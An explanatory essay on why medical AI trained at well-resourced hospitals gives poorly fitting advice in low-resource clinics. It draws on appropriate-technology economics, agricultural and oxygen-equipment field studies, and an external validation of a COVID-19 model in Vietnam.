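# Making AI recommendations conditional on the resources actually available

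## What it means to fit advice to available resources

Clinical decision support software advises health workers about particular patients. Its developers usually draw on records, guidelines and research from well-equipped hospitals, but many of the health workers who could benefit most from it work in clinics with fewer specialists, fewer medicines and less equipment. Making recommendations conditional on resources means that the software recommends the best course of action that a given clinic can carry out.

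Clinicians at Penda Health, a private chain of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, use an AI assistant. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) quote one clinician who found it generally accurate, except that it sometimes recommended "medications that aren't available in Kenya" or tests that clinics of that level seldom do. They describe such lapses as rare. The advice may have been good medicine somewhere else, but the clinician still had to think of something else to do for the patient.

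The assistant ran on GPT-4, a language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers of medical models often train them further on labelled examples of a task such as triage or treatment planning, as *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) describes. Given a patient's notes and a written instruction, the model writes an answer based on the patterns it has learned, and those patterns reflect whoever wrote the text.

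An *option* is anything a health worker could do for a patient, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug, operating, referring or waiting. A *recommendation* is the option that a human or software adviser puts forward. A *feasible option* is one that this site can carry out in full for this patient, in time and at a price the patient can afford. Feasibility also depends on the patient's circumstances, which are easy to forget. Li and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious response, a reminder to book the appointment, recommends care the patient cannot reach if the specialist is hours away, or if the patient has no childcare and can't take a day off work, even though the health system provides that care on paper.

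The *best feasible option* is the feasible option with the best expected outcome at this site. It may differ from the best option available anywhere. Removing the unavailable parts from that option may not produce the best feasible one either, because many treatments are unsafe without *supporting care*, meaning the staff, monitoring and rescue treatment they require.

A *low-resource setting* is a place where staff, tests, medicines, equipment, money or follow-up are scarcer than in the place where a technique was developed. Such settings don't follow national borders. In *Unravelling ‘low-resource settings’*, van Zyl, Badenhorst and colleagues analysed 48 rehabilitation studies whose authors had described their own setting as low-resource, and eight came from a high-income country. The shortages fell under nine themes, including money, infrastructure, geography, social support and local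 beliefs. A clinic can be well off in one of these areas and badly off in another, so a single label of "rich" or "poor" is little help in working out which options it has.

### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes the software's prediction is wrong at the new site. In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019), W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, cites a program from Washington state for identifying lung-cancer patients likely to respond to targeted drugs. It did well in Washington and quite poorly in Kentucky, partly because the health records there used different language. Patients can also differ genetically. One gene variant weakens clopidogrel, a drug used to prevent heart attack and stroke. Between 10 and 20% of people of European ancestry carry the variant, compared with 40 to 77% of Pacific Islanders, and 95% of the participants in the drug's initial studies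 were of European descent. A model trained on similar patients would overestimate the drug's benefit in Hawaii. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a review, similarly warns that models validated in academic centres may not work as well for rural patients unless they are recalibrated.

In other cases the prediction is right but nobody can act on it. Price distinguishes diagnosis from treatment here. Whether a patient has bleeding around the brain doesn't depend on whether they are in a Boston teaching hospital or a rural Nigerian clinic, but the treatment they can get does. The clinic may have no radiotherapy machine, or no way to keep a drug cold in transit. Price considers this the milder problem because a health worker can see that a recommendation is impossible and ignore it, so the software fails to help but does no active damage. He does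 think it can cause harm more slowly. If the software keeps recommending a type of scan that a community hospital can't do, the staff may press the hospital to buy the scanner, whether or not that is a sensible use of its money.

He worries more about advice that a site can follow but shouldn't, and gives chemotherapy as an example. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, doctors may reasonably give a patient a powerful combination of drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because trained oncology nurses and other specialists are there to spot trouble and step in. A community hospital may be able to obtain and administer the same drugs but lack those staff, and nothing in the recommendation would show the danger. A gentler treatment may then be the better choice.

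### Why training at the best hospitals produces the error

Price calls the general problem contextual bias, meaning error that arises when a system trained in one kind of setting is used in another, even if its training data were sound. It differs from the better-known kind of algorithmic bias, in which a program reproduces prejudice already present in its data, because it would appear even if care at the original hospital were excellent and entirely fair.

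Later writers have tended to frame the idea in terms of differences between countries. *Contextual bias, the democratization of healthcare, and medical artificial intelligence* (2022) keeps a general definition, a significant mismatch between the context of the training data and the context of use, and applies it to low- and middle-income countries. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* defines it as the deployment of algorithms from rich countries in poorer ones. That definition seems too narrow, since it would exclude Price's own example of an American community hospital.

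His argument starts with where developers get their data, which is mostly from elite hospitals because those hospitals have it. In 2008 only about one American hospital in ten had electronic records, and the early adopters were well-resourced. By 2017 nearly all hospitals had them, but turning records into a research database takes more work. Someone has to ensure that staff enter the right things in the right format, build the database and check it for errors. Federal privacy rules also require researchers either to get each patient's authorization or to remove identifying details. Large academic centres can afford all this, unlike most rural practices. By 2019 more than 500 studies of medical AI had used a single public dataset, MIMIC, whose patients all came from one Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston.

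Reputation also pushes developers toward data from elite hospitals. IBM advertised its cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, on the strength of its "expert training" by Memorial Sloan Kettering physicians, which is easier to market than training by doctors at an ordinary practice. Law adds to the pressure, though no American law requires elite data. A cautious developer may expect such data to ease approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to count as due care if an injured patient sues, and to reassure insurers deciding whether to pay. One industry insider told Price that data were a "need to have" and easier FDA review a "nice to have", so these pressures are probably far from equal. But they overlap, and Price suspects that making data from small clinics available might not, by itself, get developers to use them.

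There are exceptions. Eye photographs are so standardized that their origin matters less, and in countries such as China, where the central government mandates particular record systems, data collection is more even across hospitals. But this part of the argument still describes the field well. *Between the hype and harm*, a scoping review of health AI in sub-Saharan Africa, reports that developers still build many systems on data mainly from high-income countries. The imbalance is starker in children's medicine. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites a 2021 review in which 82% of machine-learning studies came from high-income countries and 3% from low- and middle-income ones. It also reports that most children's imaging data is in large referral hospitals in North America and Europe.

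The ranking of treatments changes with the resources available. Suppose a surgeon is removing what looks like an inflamed gallbladder, a routine keyhole operation, and sees signs of cancer. With enough skill and the right instruments, removing the cancer immediately gives the patient the best chance of long-term survival. But a slip can injure the liver or spread cancer through the abdomen, while stopping and sending the patient to a better-equipped hospital carries almost no risk beyond the delay. For the same patient and tumour, referral becomes the better option once the chance of a slip is high enough.

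A model trained only on expert surgeons' cases can't learn that outcomes depend on the surgeon's skill. To learn that an outcome depends on something, a model needs cases with it and cases without it. At an elite hospital, the skilled surgeon and the oncology nurses are always there, so the model attributes their contribution to the treatment. More records from the same hospital wouldn't help.

### Whether a doctor would catch it

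Although software only advises, Price gives several reasons to doubt that a doctor who knows the clinic will overrule bad advice. The doctor may not know better, since some surgeons in community hospitals already attempt the gallbladder operation without software recommending it. A doctor who does know better may defer anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when one has reason to think it wrong. Researchers have observed this bias in prescribing and in the reading of mammograms. Doctors who rely on software may also lose, over the years, the knowledge they would need to correct it.

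The strongest objection to a safeguard that relies on a doctor is that there may be no doctor. In 2016, Liberia had 298 doctors for 4.5 million people. Much of the appeal of medical AI is that it could bring expertise to places without experts, where this safeguard would not work.

The Penda clinician noticed that the advice called for drugs and tests that weren't available, the sort of error Price expected people to see. This is some evidence that clinicians can catch unsuitable advice, but it is not evidence that anyone would notice a recommended drug that was in stock and too dangerous to give there.

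### From prediction to documented cases

Software that recommends treatments for individual patients was still largely in development in 2019, and Price acknowledged that he could not yet point to a real instance of the problem. He had shown that the contributing factors were all present and argued that they would probably combine to cause it.

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models the clinic notes of Ugandan children with epilepsy and asked which anti-seizure drugs the treating physician had prescribed. Neurologists who reviewed the models' reasoning traced systematic errors to Western prescribing habits that took no account of local practice. The researchers believe the models had the medical knowledge but applied the wrong starting assumptions. This differs a little from Price's account, in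 which a system has no way of knowing about other settings, and it is somewhat more hopeful because assumptions may be easier to correct than ignorance.

This is evidence that the recommendations fit poorly, not that they caused harm, because the study used past records and no child took a drug on a model's recommendation. The study measured agreement with the local physician, whose choice already reflects what is in stock and what families can afford, but may not be the best feasible option.

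The misfit also occurs in rich countries. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) classifies 178 failures of a language-model system that reviewed the medicines of patients in Britain's National Health Service. Only 25 were errors of fact, and the paper classes the other 153 as failures to reason about context. Most of those 153 concerned overconfidence or the circumstances of the individual patient, so they don't all support Price's argument. The group closest to his argument, misunderstandings of how the health service delivers care, accounted for 30 of the 178 failures, or about one in six.

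### Isn't all medicine like this?

Price accepts that doctors also train in well-equipped teaching hospitals before working elsewhere, and that drug trials have always recruited unrepresentative patients. He answers that it is still worth knowing that AI shares this weakness, because its promoters offer it as a cure. He also sees two differences. A doctor who looks up a treatment in a reference book can see that it requires equipment the clinic lacks and choose something more practical, whereas many AI systems give recommendations without reasons. People also expect machine learning, unlike a drug, to improve with use, but improvement requires data on patient outcomes, which the clinics where the advice fits worst are least able to collect.

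The point about missing reasons has weakened since 2019 because language models can write out their reasoning, which is how the neurologists found the errors in the Ugandan cases. But finding those errors required neurologists, and a clinic with a neurologist available has much less need of the software. The point about improvement still looks sound wherever no one records outcomes.

Price wants public money for data collection in small clinics and an FDA requirement that developers show their systems work outside the hospitals that produced the data. He prefers these measures to labels stating where a system was trained, which he doubts would do much good. He doesn't conclude that poor clinics should go without AI, but he also warns against overcorrecting. A system trained only in rural Indian health centres would suit other such centres but lack the expertise that made the idea attractive.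 A system that never mentioned a scanner, because some hospitals have none, would serve patients poorly at hospitals that have one. This last mistake, recommending a lesser option when a better one is available, is *needless restriction*.

Finally, he cautions against comparing the software with perfection when the actual alternative is a flawed status quo, an error the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy. Liberia's 298 doctors included six ophthalmologists. Without an imperfect program to screen photographs of their eyes, most people with diabetes there would be unlikely to get a yearly visit to one of the six instead.

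## Why techniques developed in rich settings often fit poor ones badly

Price's argument about medical software resembles an older one in economics. Since the 1960s economists have asked why poor countries get so much less than rich ones out of machines, seeds and methods that anyone may buy or copy. Part of the reason seems to be that inventors design techniques for the workers, money and surroundings of the places where they expect people to use them. Economists call a technique *appropriate* if it suits the place that uses it. Much of their evidence comes from farms and factories, where people can measure output and costs, so they have been able to estimate the losses from a bad fit.

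### Progress that stays where it happens

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that people mostly improve the technique they are already using. Economists had assumed that technical progress improves every way of making a product at once. But what a factory learns about running automatic looms doesn't help a hand weaver. A firm that does research to improve a technique also has to choose which one to work on.

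Suppose a laboratory can run blood tests with an automatic analyser or a manual kit. The analyser completes 60 usable tests a day when a trained technician runs it, but only 10 when no technician is on duty, because untrained staff load it wrongly and can't clear its faults. The kit gives 30 tests a day whoever uses it. If a technician is present on a fraction *p* of days, the analyser averages 10 + 50*p* tests a day, which beats the kit only when *p* is above 0.4. A city hospital with a technician on 95% of days should buy the analyser, which will average 57.5 tests a day. A rural clinic with a technician on 10% of days would average only 15 with the analyser and should keep the kit.

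Suppose the manufacturer, which sells mostly to city hospitals, raises the analyser's output from 60 to 90 tests a day when a trained technician runs it. The city hospital's average rises to 86. The rural clinic would get only 18 tests a day from the improved machine, so it keeps using the kit, which gives it 30. The gap between them doubles, from 27.5 tests a day to 56, even though the clinic was free to use the new machine. Some places in between do gain, because the analyser now matches the kit when a technician is present on 25% of days, down from 40%. A town hospital with a technician one day in three should therefore switch.

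In 1998 Susanto Basu and David Weil built a growth model on this idea, with capital per worker in place of the technician. The model assumes that knowledge spreads instantly and that adopting a new technique costs nothing, which is unrealistic for a steel mill but fairly close to the truth for software. Poor countries still benefit slowly from improvements in the model, because they can't use them until they have built up enough capital.

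E. F. Schumacher, a British economist, was more interested in what to do about it. He wrote in *Small is Beautiful* (1973) that nearly every developing country had a modern sector, where people lived and worked much as they do in rich countries, and a non-modern sector with the vast majority of the population. Aid often seemed to widen the gap between them, since it is easier to help people who can already help themselves. He proposed an "intermediate technology", cheap enough for ordinary people but more productive than their traditional tools. In the laboratory example, this would be a device that gave 40 tests a day no matter who used it. Critics could object that this leaves the poor with second-rate equipment. Recent history offers some support for working with local conditions. Moscona, Nunn and Robinson argue in *Searching for Fish in Trees (緣木求魚)?* that many of the most successful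 development policies of recent decades took a society's existing traits as given, though they have culture and social structure in mind more than equipment.

### Inventing for the customers who pay

Acemoglu and Zilibotti's *Productivity Differences* (2001) offers an explanation for why inventors would keep improving the analyser and neglect the kit. Over 90% of the world's research and development spending was in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Firms there had little hope of collecting royalties in poor countries, where patent protection was weak, so they designed for customers at home, who employed many skilled workers.

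Their model has two kinds of machine, one that only skilled workers can use and one that only unskilled workers can use. Inventors put more effort into whichever kind has more users at home, and poor countries then take up the same machines. If machines cost the same everywhere and skilled workers have no general advantage, a country's output is proportional to

[√(N_L × L) + √(N_H × H)]²

where L and H are the numbers of unskilled and skilled workers, and N_L and N_H are the numbers of machine types available to each group. Imagine a rich country with 80 skilled and 20 unskilled workers, a poor country with the reverse, and inventors who can develop 100 types of machine. The rich country does best with 80 types for its skilled workers and 20 for the others, which gives it an output of (20 + 80)² = 10,000. The poor country has the same machines and gets (40 + 40)² = 6,400. It has just as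 many workers, so the whole 36% shortfall comes from the mix of machines. Had the inventors been working for the poor country, it would be the one producing 10,000.

Acemoglu and Zilibotti illustrate the mismatch with a truck engine. In the early 1960s the American company Cummins arranged for Komatsu in Japan and Kirloskar in India to build the same model. The Japanese plant quickly matched American quality and cost. The Indian plant's costs were 3.5 to 4.1 times the American level, apparently because its workers lacked the technical skill to convert the techniques and draw up new specifications. Japan and India differed in many other ways, so this single case is weak evidence. Millers in Kenya avoided the same problem. Most of them ground maize with a hammer mill, in part because the more efficient roller mill took more skill to run and repair. For a miller without that skill, the hammer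 mill may well have been the best feasible option.

Acemoglu and Zilibotti also looked at 27 manufacturing industries in 22 countries. Productivity in poor countries averaged 30% of the American level in the nine most skill-intensive industries and 22% in the nine least skill-intensive. If these countries only lacked access to advanced technology, one would expect the larger gap to be in the skill-intensive industries. This suggests that access isn't the main problem. It is weaker evidence that biased design is, because, as Acemoglu and Zilibotti acknowledge, other models with shared technology would predict the same pattern.

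To see how much mismatch could matter, they compared two predictions of output per worker in poor countries. A standard model, which accounted for capital and schooling, predicted 41% of the American level. Their own model predicted 28%, and the true figure was 21%. If their model is roughly right, mismatch could therefore explain about two thirds of the standard model's error.

Under this theory, poor countries can still benefit from foreign techniques. A more recent review, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson's *Technology and Economic Development* (2026), points to the antibiotics and public health measures that brought very large gains in life expectancy to developing countries from the 1950s onward. A clinic needs little besides the tablets to treat a patient with antibiotics. Techniques that depend heavily on the people and equipment around them are the ones likely to work badly in a new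 setting. In the review's growth model, a country whose techniques fit poorly ends up growing as fast as the leaders but at a permanently lower level of income, because copying gets easier the further behind a country is.

### Seeds bred for other people's pests

Skills are hard to measure and tend to go together with schooling, wealth and good government, so it is hard to isolate the effect of fit. The effect is easier to isolate with insects and plant diseases because scientists know where they occur. A maize variety that resists a particular insect is worth little where that insect is absent, and a seed company has little reason to breed resistance to pests that don't affect its customers' crops.

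Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, combined data on new plant varieties, patents, crop output and the global distribution of crop pests and pathogens. They found that innovation concentrates on the growing conditions of the countries that lead in technology. Countries with different conditions receive fewer new varieties and produce less. Using a model to aggregate these estimates, they attribute 15 to 20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries to technology that doesn't suit local conditions.

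### When the official advice loses money

Farming also provides a direct test of expert advice. The Kenyan Ministry of Agriculture recommended that maize farmers use hybrid seed together with fertilizer, because the combination had raised yields by 40 to 100% on experimental farms. In Busia, a fairly poor district in the west of the country, only 24% of the farmers surveyed had used fertilizer in the previous year. Either the rest were missing an opportunity or the advice didn't suit them.

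Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008), in *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, ran six field trials over three years from July 2000. They picked farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools, and field workers measured out three adjacent 30-square-metre plots on each farm. In the early trials, one randomly chosen plot received fertilizer when the maize was knee-high, which farmers call top dressing. Another received the ministry's full package of hybrid seed, fertilizer at planting and top dressing. The farmer planted the third with traditional seed and used no fertilizer. A charity paid for the supplies, and its staff helped apply them and weighed the harvest. Later trials compared different amounts of top dressing, measured in teaspoons per planting hole. The official recommendation was one teaspoon.

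| Treatment | Average increase in yield | Average return on money spent, over one season | Observations of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon of top dressing | 28% | 5% | 112 |
| ½ teaspoon of top dressing | 48% | 36% | 202 |
| 1 teaspoon of top dressing | 63% | −11% | 274 |
| Full official package | 91% | −39% | 85 |

The package raised yields about as much as the ministry had predicted, by 91%, which was near the top of the range from the experimental farms. But for every 100 shillings the package cost, it produced only about 61 shillings' worth of extra maize. Duflo and her colleagues valued the maize at the high price it reaches just before the next harvest, so a farmer who had to sell straight after harvesting would have lost more.

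Half a teaspoon of top dressing earned back its cost plus 36%. On a typical farm, that would add about 1,100 shillings to a season's income, more than a month's agricultural wages. To arrive at this option, farmers had to halve the recommended dose as well as drop the hybrid seed and planting fertilizer from the package, since the full teaspoon of top dressing also lost money on average.

The standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved an average, is about 10 percentage points for the package, so there is little doubt that it lost money in these trials. It is 17 points for the half teaspoon, which is probably profitable, but by an uncertain amount. The loss on the full teaspoon could be due to chance. Only the first two trials included the package, so conditions in those seasons may partly explain why it did worse than the half teaspoon. Duflo and colleagues also acknowledge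 that the package might be profitable on farms that can supply other inputs to go with it, much as Price's chemotherapy might be the right choice in a hospital with oncology nurses.

This experiment offers little evidence that every farmer needs individual advice. Education, land and past use of fertilizer did not predict who would profit, and all the recorded characteristics together, including location, explained only 8% of the variation. Measurements from such small plots are noisy and could hide real differences. Still, one better recommendation for the whole district might have brought most of the benefit.

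Farmers couldn't always manage to buy even the profitable dose. In related work, the same researchers offered farmers fertilizer at full market price, with free delivery, immediately after the harvest. The share of farmers using fertilizer rose by at least 33%, about as much as if the price had been cut in half. Free delivery later in the season, when the crop needed the fertilizer, had no effect. The researchers suspect that farmers find it hard to save and that their choices are not fully rational. Whether a farmer acts on an adviser's recommendation can therefore depend on the date.

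### The right advice without the money

Soils in Tanzania vary, and fertilizer is scarce. Farmers there applied an average of 15.9 kg of chemical fertilizer per hectare in 2018, compared with 128.8 kg in the United States, according to World Bank data that the University of Illinois cites in *Tanzania field trial finds soil testing and subsidies can increase fertilizer use*. Farmers might use little fertilizer because nobody can tell them which kind their field needs, or because they can't afford it.

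*The joint effects of information and financing constraints on technology adoption* (Harou et al., 2022) used a field experiment to separate these explanations. One group of farmers received fertilizer recommendations based on tests of their own soil, another received vouchers toward the cost of supplies, and a third received both.

The farmers who received only recommendations used no fertilizer, because they couldn't pay for it. Those who received only vouchers bought more fertilizer but harvested no more maize, because it didn't supply what their soil lacked. Yields rose among the farmers who received both. These results clearly show that accurate, site-specific advice can be worthless to someone who can't afford to follow it, and that money can be wasted without such advice.

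*Relaxing credit and information constraints* covers five years, while most studies of farm supplies in sub-Saharan Africa cover one to three. After the vouchers ended, farmers whose yields had improved went back to using little fertilizer and their harvests fell back too, as the University of Illinois reports in *Tanzania fertilizer use increased after intervention, but changes were not sustained*. A recommendation for their own plot was not enough to keep them buying, even though they had seen it work.

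### Machines that hospitals can't keep running

Hospitals in poor countries have long had the same problem, and it has been expensive. Companies in rich countries develop almost all medical technology, and much of it is unsuitable for poorer countries, according to an Imperial College London study summarised in *Donated medical equipment inappropriate for developing countries, report shows* (Noble, 2012).

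*Effectiveness of medical equipment donations to improve health systems* (Perry and Malkin, 2011) found that 38.3% of 112,040 pieces of medical equipment in the developing world were out of service, though people often say that most of it is broken. The share ranged from under 1% in one country to 47% in another. The main causes were a lack of training, poor equipment management and inadequate infrastructure, all of which are external to the machines.

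*Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings*, a review, gives worse estimates. It reports that up to 70% of the medical equipment in sub-Saharan Africa comes from donors, and that only 10 to 30% of donated equipment ever becomes operational. If both figures are right, roughly half or more of the region's equipment is out of use, which is more than Perry and Malkin found in any country. The two sources may cover different equipment, since a survey of a hospital's equipment can easily miss donated machines that were never unpacked. A broken machine also doesn't prove a bad fit, because a suitable one will stop working too if nobody maintains it.

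Oxygen concentrators show more clearly how the surroundings matter. A concentrator takes in room air, removes most of the nitrogen and gives the patient what remains. It frees a hospital from depending on cylinder deliveries, but it needs electricity for as long as the patient needs oxygen. *Providing oxygen to children in hospitals*, a review of oxygen projects, found that several had started with poor-quality or broken equipment, often from international donors, that did not suit its users or the local environment. Heat and humidity were a particular problem, and concentrators that had not been tested in them tended to fail early.

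Oxygen concentrators also need a steady electricity supply to work safely. In *Healthcare-provider perceptions of barriers to oxygen therapy for paediatric patients*, health workers in eastern Uganda described power cuts that lasted for days and sometimes weeks, during which their concentrators were useless. A doctor in Sierra Leone told the commission behind *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access* (2025) that patients on concentrators had died during the five minutes the generator sometimes took to start. Swings in voltage also shorten the machines' lives.

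The power supply can also change which source of oxygen is cheapest. The commission cites a study of plants in India that make oxygen on site. When a plant switched from the mains to a diesel generator, its oxygen cost 7.5 times as much.

Staff don't always notice that a machine is failing. In southwest Nigeria, researchers who tested equipment in secondary-level hospitals found faulty concentrators that were delivering poor-quality oxygen without their users knowing. *Providing oxygen to children and newborns* lists the explanations staff gave, including donations of poor machines and a lack of spare parts. Staff took the unfit concentrators out of use once they had the test results. Price hopes that health workers will spot an impossible recommendation, but that hope doesn't cover a case like this, in which the equipment is present, switched on and apparently working.

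A hospital can sometimes make an unsuitable machine work. *Implementation and 8-year follow-up of an uninterrupted oxygen supply system* (Bradley, Light and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at a 42-bed hospital in The Gambia replaced cylinders with concentrators as the main source of oxygen, installed a backup power supply and trained the staff. When the team reviewed the system's maintenance and costs eight years later, they found that it had saved at least 51% on the oxygen supply. The concentrators worked because the team had also planned for the electricity and the staff, though the hospital probably had more technical help than an ordinary government hospital would, since Britain's Medical Research Council ran it.

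### What is different about software

Breeding a new seed takes years, and a factory has to redesign a machine before it can sell a different version. But advice costs almost nothing to copy, and the same program can give different answers to a city hospital and a rural clinic. This weakens one of the main reasons for inappropriate technology, which is that a manufacturer with limited money has to choose between improving the analyser and improving the kit. A software developer can serve both laboratories with one product.

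Low-cost advice is attractive in farming because human advisers can be scarce. Kenya, for example, has fewer than one government adviser for every 1,000 farmers. Cole, Harigaya and colleagues (2025), in *Using Satellites and Phones to Evaluate and Promote Agricultural Technology Adoption*, studied a low-cost service in India that gave farmers customized advice about soil nutrients. Farmers who received it reported managing their fertilizer better, though people may overstate how closely they follow advice.

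A program can adapt its advice only to the information it has about a site. In Tanzania, somebody had to test each farmer's soil, and using the software elsewhere would have required new soil tests. The work of fitting a technique to a place therefore shifts from redesigning the product to collecting local information and keeping it up to date.

Developers also still have reasons to serve the customers who pay. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that AI models may not suit developing countries if developers optimize them for advanced economies and design them to save what is scarce in those economies. A program that saves a radiologist's time, for instance, is of little use to a clinic that has never had a radiologist. They present this as an implication of their theory, and the problem may be less serious for general-purpose models, which people can use in many ways the developers didn't plan.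 But a model's ability to vary its advice easily doesn't give anyone a reason to find out whether the advice works in a poor clinic.

Even advice that is well adapted to a farmer's situation doesn't supply the fertilizer the farmer may need to follow it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua et al., 2026) describes five AI services that answer farmers' questions in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, built by teams funded by the Gates Foundation between 2023 and early 2025. A farmer can ask by phone, in Swahili for example, when to plant beans. The system translates the question, looks up the weather forecast and relevant farming guidance, and speaks an answer within about 5 to 8 seconds. Some services also used soil maps or market prices, so much of the advice already depended on where the farmer was.

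A survey of more than 800 users found them unusually satisfied. Researchers asked how likely they were to recommend the service, then subtracted the percentage of unenthusiastic users from the percentage of enthusiastic ones. The average score was 60, compared with benchmarks of 26 for digital farming services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. But half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the supplies. Because this figure excludes farmers who did apply the advice, it doesn't show how often the services recommended something users couldn't get or afford. The problem could be larger among typical smallholders, because 30% of those surveyed had a degree or other higher qualification and may find it easier to pay. Collis and colleagues, who work for the organizations that funded and ran the project, conclude that the information was not always tailored enough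 to farmers' circumstances. They want to connect the services with others that help farmers overcome these constraints.

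## Testing whether a model's predictions hold at a new site

Advice about a patient usually rests on a prediction, such as how likely the patient is to have an infection or respond to a drug. Hospitals can check in advance whether a model will predict as badly for them as the lung-cancer program did in Kentucky. They do this through *external validation*, testing a finished model on data from a site that wasn't involved in building it. They can often use old records, so the test doesn't affect any patient's care.

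The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Match the inputs. Testers list everything the model takes in, find the same items in the local records and check that units and definitions agree.
2. Check which inputs the site routinely measures. If a clinic seldom does one of the blood tests, the model will have to work without it.
3. Run the model unchanged on patients whose outcomes the site already knows.
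4. Measure discrimination and calibration.
5. If the results are poor, adjust the threshold at which the model raises an alarm, or retrain the model on local data. Then test it again on patients whose records played no part in the adjustment.

*Discrimination* is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who have a condition than to patients who don't. Researchers usually report it as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

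*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of infection, about 20 of them should have one. A model can discriminate well and still have poor calibration. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would keep the patients in the same order and leave the AUROC unchanged, but the probabilities would all be too low. Calibration matters a great deal to a health worker deciding whether a patient's risk justifies a day's journey to hospital.

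Many models reduce the score to a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the model clears. A nurse can't judge from these two figures alone how far to trust a particular result, because that also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a test for an infection has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, and two hospitals each use it on 2,000 patients.

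| | 5% of patients infected | 70% of patients infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, and flagged | 85 | 1,190 |
| Infected, but missed | 15 | 210 |
| Not infected, and cleared | 1,520 | 480 |
| Not infected, but flagged | 380 | 120 |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 99% | 70% |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 18% | 91% |

The first hospital could reasonably send patients with negative results to an ordinary ward. If the second did the same, nearly a third of the patients it sent there would be infected.

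A difference in prevalence also upsets calibration, but that part is easy to correct if nothing else has changed. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and Bayes' rule gives

new odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease at the new site ÷ odds of disease at the old site)

If developers trained a model where 5% of patients had the disease and a hospital uses it where 70% do, the ratio in brackets is about 44. A predicted probability of 20% (odds of 0.25) then becomes 92% (odds of about 11). The correction works only if the model's inputs are distributed the same way among infected patients at both sites, and likewise among uninfected patients, which is often not the case in practice.

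### A COVID-19 model in Vietnam

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, carried out most of this procedure with a model that identifies COVID-19 from the vital signs and blood tests taken when a patient arrives. Their data came from four hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service and two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi.

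They trained the model only on patients from Oxford, one of the British groups. The training data combined 701 patients who had COVID-19 in the first wave with uninfected patients chosen from 114,957 visits before the pandemic. There were 20 uninfected patients for each infected one, so prevalence was about 5%. They then tested the model on 72,223 later or separate patients from the four British groups, where prevalence ranged from 4% to 12%, and on 3,431 patients in Vietnam, where it was 75% in Ho Chi Minh City and 65% in Hanoi.

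The Vietnamese registry had only 14 of the 25 British measurements and lacked some that earlier versions of the model had used. Albumin, alkaline phosphatase and C-reactive protein, all standard blood tests in the British data, were not routine on admission at the Vietnamese hospitals. The registry also lacked counts of eosinophils and basophils, two types of white blood cell that had strongly influenced the earlier models' predictions. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a version on the 14 shared measurements. Losing the other tests made the model worse even in Britain, before it was tested on Vietnamese patients. Its AUROC there was between 0.76 and 0.82, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the earlier models.

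The Vietnamese data may also include values entered in the wrong unit. The lowest haemoglobin level was 11 grams per litre, which is barely credible, but some laboratories report haemoglobin in grams per decilitre, and 11 would be unremarkable in that unit. The researchers kept such values to see how the model performed on real records.

The neural-network version of the model, run unchanged, had an AUROC of 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, where it was hardly better than chance. Its threshold was meant to catch 85% of infected patients. In Ho Chi Minh City it caught 91%, but it also flagged 86% of the patients who didn't have COVID-19. Those figures imply that a negative result would have been right only about a third of the time. Sensitivity at the chosen threshold also varied within Britain, from 0.69 to 0.84, although the AUROC stayed fairly steady.

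A new threshold would have helped little in Vietnam, because it trades missed cases against false alarms without changing the AUROC. In an earlier study of British hospitals, the same group had found that *transfer learning*, continuing to train an existing model on local data, worked better than a new threshold alone. In Vietnam they took the earliest 40% of patients at one hospital and used half of them to continue training the Oxford model and half to set the threshold. They then tested the result on that hospital's remaining patients and on patients at the other hospital. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch on the same local patients.

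| Model | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Oxford model, with missing tests filled in | 0.590 | 0.522 |
| Oxford model, retrained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford model, retrained in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| New model from Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| New model from Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

In Ho Chi Minh City, retraining the British model on about 360 local patients gave the best result. It was clearly better than training a model there from scratch, so the British data was still useful. In Hanoi, the two approaches worked about equally well. But even the retrained models wrongly flagged between 58% and 67% of the patients who didn't have COVID-19, so few hospitals would want to rely on them.

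The researchers estimated the Vietnamese patients' 11 missing measurements by combining the values of British patients who had similar results on the 14 shared measurements. This made little difference on its own, perhaps because these estimates were not measurements of the Vietnamese patients themselves. Combined with retraining, it brought the AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.73, though the gain over retraining alone could be due to chance.

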